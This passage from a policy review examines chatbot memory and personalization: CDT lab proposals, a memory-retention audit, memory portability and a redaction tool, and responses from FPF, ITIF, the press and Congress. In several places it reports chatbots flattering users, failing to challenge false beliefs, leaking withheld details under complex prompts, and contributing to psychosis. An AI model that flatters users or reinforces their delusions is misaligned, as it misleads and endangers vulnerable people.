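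Systems also vary widely in how much they save once memory is on. From ordinary chats with no request to remember anything, ChatGPT stored 81% of the facts and Claude stored 31%. Claude still stored all of the financial facts, which are sensitive. The gap between the two systems suggests that developers have considerable room to choose more cautious defaults without giving up memory.

Jarin and colleagues go further and propose that regulators encourage companies to make memory opt-in. They also propose controls that depend on sensitivity, so that a system might use a low-risk preference freely but need consent or a PIN to use a medical fact. Opt-in memory would protect people who don't know the feature exists, but some people who would benefit from it would never find it. A default that saves food preferences but asks before saving a diagnosis might be a reasonable compromise, if the software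 can recognize a diagnosis.

### Testing with memory turned on

Joshi and Bogen ask developers to test their systems under realistic conditions, with memory in use, and to give independent researchers the access they need to do the same. Jarin and colleagues' experience suggests that outside access was still poor in mid-2026. The companies' programming interfaces had no memory features, so the researchers had to automate a web browser to use the chatbots' ordinary websites. They logged in by hand to get past CAPTCHAs and two-factor checks. They dropped Grok because its bot detection interfered with the automation, and Mistral's assistant because free accounts allowed only about 25 messages a day. Collecting the data took about 400 hours.

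This audit used invented people, so companies could support similar work by providing test accounts with memory turned on and higher message limits, without exposing anyone's conversations.

### Moving memories, and CDT's own tool

Companies have been more willing to help people import memories from a competitor, a feature that helps them win over users whose history would otherwise keep them with a rival. Still, the Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) raises the concern that companies will go back to using people's data to lock them in.

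Google introduced a memory import for Gemini in March 2026. The user copies a prompt from Gemini, gives it to the old assistant and pastes the reply into Gemini. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, describes the sample reply in Google's demonstration, a "User Onboarding Memory Log", and points out that software, not a person, assembled it from remarks scattered over months of chats. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* describes transfers in both directions, with imports available on free and paid plans.

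Google's method relies on the old chatbot to list its memories, and that list may be incomplete. When Jarin and colleagues asked ChatGPT a general question about its memories, it listed 31% of the facts, less than half of what it gave in response to specific questions. Google's prompt may do better, but users can't easily tell what is missing.

Transferring the chats themselves avoids this problem, but users mostly can't choose which chats to take. According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (2026), most major chatbots let users download their conversations, and Google and Meta accept chat files from other services. The Data Transfer Initiative, the nonprofit that published *AI & Data Portability*, has developed a common format for such files, covering messages, context and metadata. Users who want to keep their recipes may end up also moving chats about a health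 scare or a family argument. The new company's terms, including its rules on training, then apply to everything they transfer.

CDT built Selective Memory, an open-source tool released in 2026, to add that choice. The user downloads her history from ChatGPT or Claude and opens the file in the tool, which runs on her own device. Keyword and pattern rules flag conversations that may be sensitive, such as those about health, money or location. She decides which conversations to keep and what to redact, then saves a cleaned file for the new service. CDT describes the tool as a demonstration meant to prompt AI companies to act.

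Keyword rules are a crude way to find sensitive material in ordinary conversation. A rule that looks for "diabetes" would miss a chat about why someone has stopped eating chocolate. Tech and Social Cohesion also questions the choice of categories. In places such as Goma or Aleppo, revealing a person's ethnicity, religion or attendance at a protest may be more dangerous than revealing their finances. The code is open, so local groups could add their own rules.

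The tool also requires users to install Python, a programming language, and to review conversations one at a time. That makes it impractical for many of the people the lab worries about when it says privacy shouldn't depend on users' effort. Users must also first download their entire chat history, which leaves a readable copy on their device. Tech and Social Cohesion gives the example of an activist whose phone is searched at a checkpoint. It proposes that companies build selection and redaction into their export and import screens, which would remove the need for Python and could keep sensitive chats out of the downloaded file.

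## How was the work received?

People outside CDT have used the lab's warnings more than its proposals for designing memory. In an early example from July 2025, Helen Toner wrote in her introduction to Bogen's essay that the brief kept reminding her of two stories she had read elsewhere. In one, Facebook identified moments when users felt worthless or vulnerable and sold that information to advertisers, who could offer beauty products to a teenage girl after she deleted a selfie. In the other, chatbots were driving users to psychosis, divorce and suicide, with "rudimentary personalization features" contributing in some cases.

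Toner gave no evidence of how much memory contributed to those cases. She also calls Bogen a friend and collaborator, so her endorsement is not independent. The introduction did give Bogen a platform for her appeal to people who work on AI safety.

### Press, newsletters and a webinar

The Columbia Journalism Review's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) cites Bogen's deletion test as evidence that users have less control than companies promise. The article puts her finding alongside three pieces of research that published counts: the MIT and Penn State experiments on sycophancy, the study of stored ChatGPT memories, and Microsoft's work on memory poisoning. It doesn't mention that Bogen's essay gave no procedure, or that a reader of the essay had failed to reproduce the result. Someone who read only the article could easily assume that the lab had published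 a comparable study, but the larger audit that supports the lab's claim came later.

CJR also says that 28% of the ChatGPT memories contain sensitive personal data, but the study's figure covers personal data of any kind.

The article's argument about incentives is close to Bogen's, though it relies on other sources. It reports that OpenAI's advertising pilot passed $100 million in annualized revenue within six weeks, and that people in a study published in Science rated sycophantic answers as higher quality and were more willing to reuse the models that gave them. CJR also acknowledges that, as of April 2026, no study had directly tested how personalization affects which news and news sources people see.

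Project Liberty's newsletter *Your data is AI's memory* (2026) borrows the phrase "information soup" from Joshi and Bogen's MIT Technology Review article. Joshi and Bogen used it for what happens when an assistant mixes data from separate parts of a person's life. The newsletter applies it to agents that combine data and pass it along outside its original context. In its hypothetical example, an AI system infers that someone who searches for gluten-free restaurants has celiac disease, and the guess begins to affect the person's health insurance options.

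Project Liberty is somewhat less critical of existing products than the lab is. It calls Claude's separate project memories and the separation of ChatGPT Health "workable baselines" that need more rigor, while Joshi and Bogen emphasize how blunt these separations are. Project Liberty also promotes its own remedy, a user-controlled layer that would sit between people and AI systems and limit what passes through. The lab's requests mostly concern how developers build the memory itself.

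In February 2026, George Washington University's Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub held a webinar on the roadmap. Bogen spoke, and the discussant was Matthew Reisman, vice president for US policy at the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a nonprofit that works on data practices. The university's announcement does not indicate whether Reisman agreed with the roadmap.

### Citations in research and testimony

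The clearest citations come from FPF, whose September 2025 issue brief links to both the lab's May brief and Bogen's essay. Clear evidence that academics have used the work is harder to find. Jarin and colleagues, who ran the large deletion audit, cite CDT's May 2026 press release about manipulative design in chatbots, but that is a separate project, so the citation doesn't show that the lab's memory work prompted the audit.

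Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, made similar arguments to a House subcommittee in November 2025. In her written testimony, *Safeguarding Data Privacy and Well-Being for AI Chatbot Users* (King, 2025), she warned that people disclose health information to chatbots that medical privacy law doesn't cover, and that companies have strong incentives to reuse it in other contexts. She asked for better access for vetted researchers. She also pointed out that a chatbot trained to withhold details such as phone numbers may still reveal them in response to a complicated prompt, which is close to Bogen's concern about systems that suppress a fact without deleting it.

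King does not cite the lab. She relies partly on her own study of six US developers' privacy policies, which found that all six used consumers' chats for training by default and that half appeared to keep chats indefinitely. She is also mainly concerned with limiting the personal data that goes into training, while Sampson and Bogen wanted more attention to the data that companies collect and use apart from training. Her testimony is therefore evidence that others saw similar problems, but not that the lab influenced Congress. One witness's footnotes are also weak evidence of how many officials have read the lab's work.

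### Is the problem memory or character?

Berrick and Gray's (2025) FPF brief in *Concepts in AI Governance* distinguishes personalization from personality, which public debate often treats together. They define personalization as adapting to a user's preferences, behavior, history or context, which is close to the lab's definition. Personality means a chatbot's human-like character, such as a friendly voice, a sense of humor or an invented life story. A chatbot can have a strong personality while knowing nothing about its user. Their examples include "Monday", a custom version of ChatGPT designed to be snappy and moody.

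Berrick and Gray attribute delusional behavior and emotional dependency mainly to personality. Developers often train models on human ratings, which can teach a model to please the user when it should challenge a false belief. A flirtatious or apparently devoted companion can encourage attachment, and an attached user may keep paying to subscribe. Berrick and Gray also class the impersonation of real people as a personality issue, along with users' tendency to confide more in a chatbot that seems to care.

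The risks they attribute to personalization are closer to those on the lab's list: exposure of personal data, increasingly intimate inferences, addictive products, and answers that reinforce a user's biases.

By this classification, the psychosis cases that Toner mentioned belong mostly under personality, so deleting every memory would not stop a chatbot from flattering its users. For personality risks, Berrick and Gray suggest that chatbots challenge harmful beliefs, direct people in crisis to help, and make clear that they are not human and have no feelings. They also consider time limits. For personalization, they suggest retention periods, protective defaults for sensitive data, and processing on the user's device. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) repeated this advice in the last post of its blog series *"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems*.

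The distinction also helps explain which laws apply. Stored conversations and inferences fall under privacy law, while many of the early injury lawsuits concern chatbots' human-like influence, so a company could follow all of the lab's advice on memory and still face such a lawsuit. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, for example, concerns the suicide of a 14-year-old boy who had formed a romantic attachment to chatbots imitating characters from *Game of Thrones*. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed the negligence and product liability claims to proceed.

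However, the two causes are hard to separate in an actual conversation, and Berrick and Gray don't claim otherwise. They write that a companion that recalls intimate details can give the false impression that it understands and cares about the user, making delusions more likely. Sycophancy can also come from both causes, since the models Jain and colleagues tested showed some without memory and, in several cases, more with it. A company investigating a harmful chat would need to rerun it with memory on and off to learn how much memory contributed.

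Berrick and Gray build on the lab's work without disputing it. Their list of personalization methods closely follows the lab's. They also advise companies to test whether a deletion feature only suppresses information temporarily, in a passage that appears to draw on Bogen's essay. Their brief was published three months before the roadmap, so it does not respond to the roadmap's proposals on structure and provenance.

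### A case for fewer limits

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a science and technology policy think tank, gives much more weight to the benefits. In May 2026, ITIF president Daniel Castro wrote *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy*, which starts from the economist Herbert Simon's point that abundant information makes attention scarce. Nobody can compare every product or read every search result. Castro argues that a system that remembers people's needs gives them more practical control over their lives, because they spend less effort sorting options and repeating themselves. A worker doesn't have to explain a project again in every chat, and someone with a disability doesn't have to keep restating their needs.

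Castro also expects some of the fears about AI memory to fade, as fears about radio tags did. In the 2000s, activists called the tags that shops attached to products "spy chips" and warned of mass surveillance, but the tags were mostly used for ordinary purposes such as inventory, road tolls and hotel keys. He still accepts that fraud, discrimination and manipulation need regulation.

Bogen also argues from history, but her precedent is social media. Neither comparison is enough to predict what will happen with chatbots. An assistant's memory is more like a personalized feed than a radio tag in at least one respect, because it can change what a person reads. But an assistant also does work its user asked for, so Castro's emphasis on usefulness is fairer here than it would be for a feed.

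His evidence about what people want is weaker. He notes that people say in surveys that they worry about privacy but keep using personalized services, and even pay for them. This shows that they value the services, but not that they accept all the data collection behind them, particularly when most assistants turn memory on by default.

ITIF and the lab agree on more than their tone suggests. Both want people to be able to see, change or delete what a system retains about them. Both also support moving data between services so that a company can't use a person's history to lock them in. Castro shares the lab's doubt about relying on consent, though for his own reason. He thinks constant permission prompts make products tiresome and leave people with less real control.

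They share that doubt but disagree about defaults. The lab wants protective ones, while Castro wants routine personalization to work without repeated requests for permission, with a right to opt out where feasible and appropriate. Berrick and Gray are closer to the lab on this, suggesting opt-in consent and different defaults for a chat about mental health than for one about restaurants.

The two organizations also disagree about limits on data. Purpose limitation is central to the lab's advice, while Castro lists it, along with collecting only necessary data, among the GDPR requirements that make personalized services harder to build. He cites research linking the GDPR to lower investment in European technology start-ups and greater market concentration. Those are real drawbacks, but the research concerns a broad law, not a rule that keeps a diagnosis out of a job application. He also points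 to AI features that reached Europe late, but one of his two sources, a news report about Apple, attributes the delay to antitrust regulation, so it is weak evidence about the effects of privacy rules.

Castro's central principle is to "regulate harmful outcomes, not memory, learning, or personalization itself". This would leave developers free to find uses for memory that a regulator hadn't anticipated. But someone has to notice the harm, and users often can't tell which memory shaped an answer. The lab's preventive rules would help in such cases, though they would sometimes keep a system from using a fact that would have improved the answer.

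Sampson and Bogen also warn that companies could charge people according to their assumed willingness to pay. As evidence that firms can adopt safeguards themselves, Castro cites Uber's public commitment not to base prices on personal characteristics. His source is Uber's own transparency report, which doesn't establish whether Uber keeps that commitment. Bogen is less willing to rely on such promises, and in her July essay she counted voluntary efforts among the strategies that had failed with social media.

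Castro and the lab disagree partly because they are addressing different audiences. Castro is advising lawmakers against rigid rules, while much of the lab's technical advice is for developers. A company could separate health memories from work memories without any new law, and doing so would not conflict with any of ITIF's six principles. Castro's proportionality principle, which treats low-risk conveniences differently from sensitive uses, would support a version of the lab's category rules.

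ITIF addresses the same question as the lab but barely responds to the lab's work. Castro cites Joshi and Bogen's article once, in an endnote, as an example of concern about AI memory, and doesn't discuss their proposals. He criticizes people who would treat all data as dangerous, but that criticism isn't aimed at the lab, which wants systems to distinguish between kinds of memory.

### Influence on products and laws

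No known document credits the lab's work on memory with changing a product or a law. In a promotional email, the Center for Democracy & Technology calls the lab "a leading public interest voice" and says it gives developers practical advice on subjects including personalized AI, but the email is not evidence that any company took the advice. The lab's best-documented influence is on FPF's guidance, which adopted the lab's account of the techniques.

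Several products have moved in the direction the lab wanted, but the timing or the companies' own interests offer a simpler explanation than the lab's influence. OpenAI already let people view and delete saved memories when the lab's first brief came out, and Sampson and Bogen included a picture of the feature in that brief. Claude's project memories and ChatGPT Health were already public when Joshi and Bogen discussed them in January 2026. Google and Anthropic had their own commercial reasons to build memory import. The lab may have influenced some of these decisions in private conversations, but showing this would require evidence from the companies or CDT.

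State laws show a similar pattern. Much of the 2025 legislation that Berrick and Gray describe addresses personality. New York, for example, requires companion chatbots to remind users at least every three hours during long sessions that they are not talking to a human. Utah's HB 452 is closer to the lab's concerns because it applies purpose limitation to one kind of product, barring suppliers of mental health chatbots from using what a person types to choose or tailor advertisements. Utah enacted it before the lab published its first brief on personalization.
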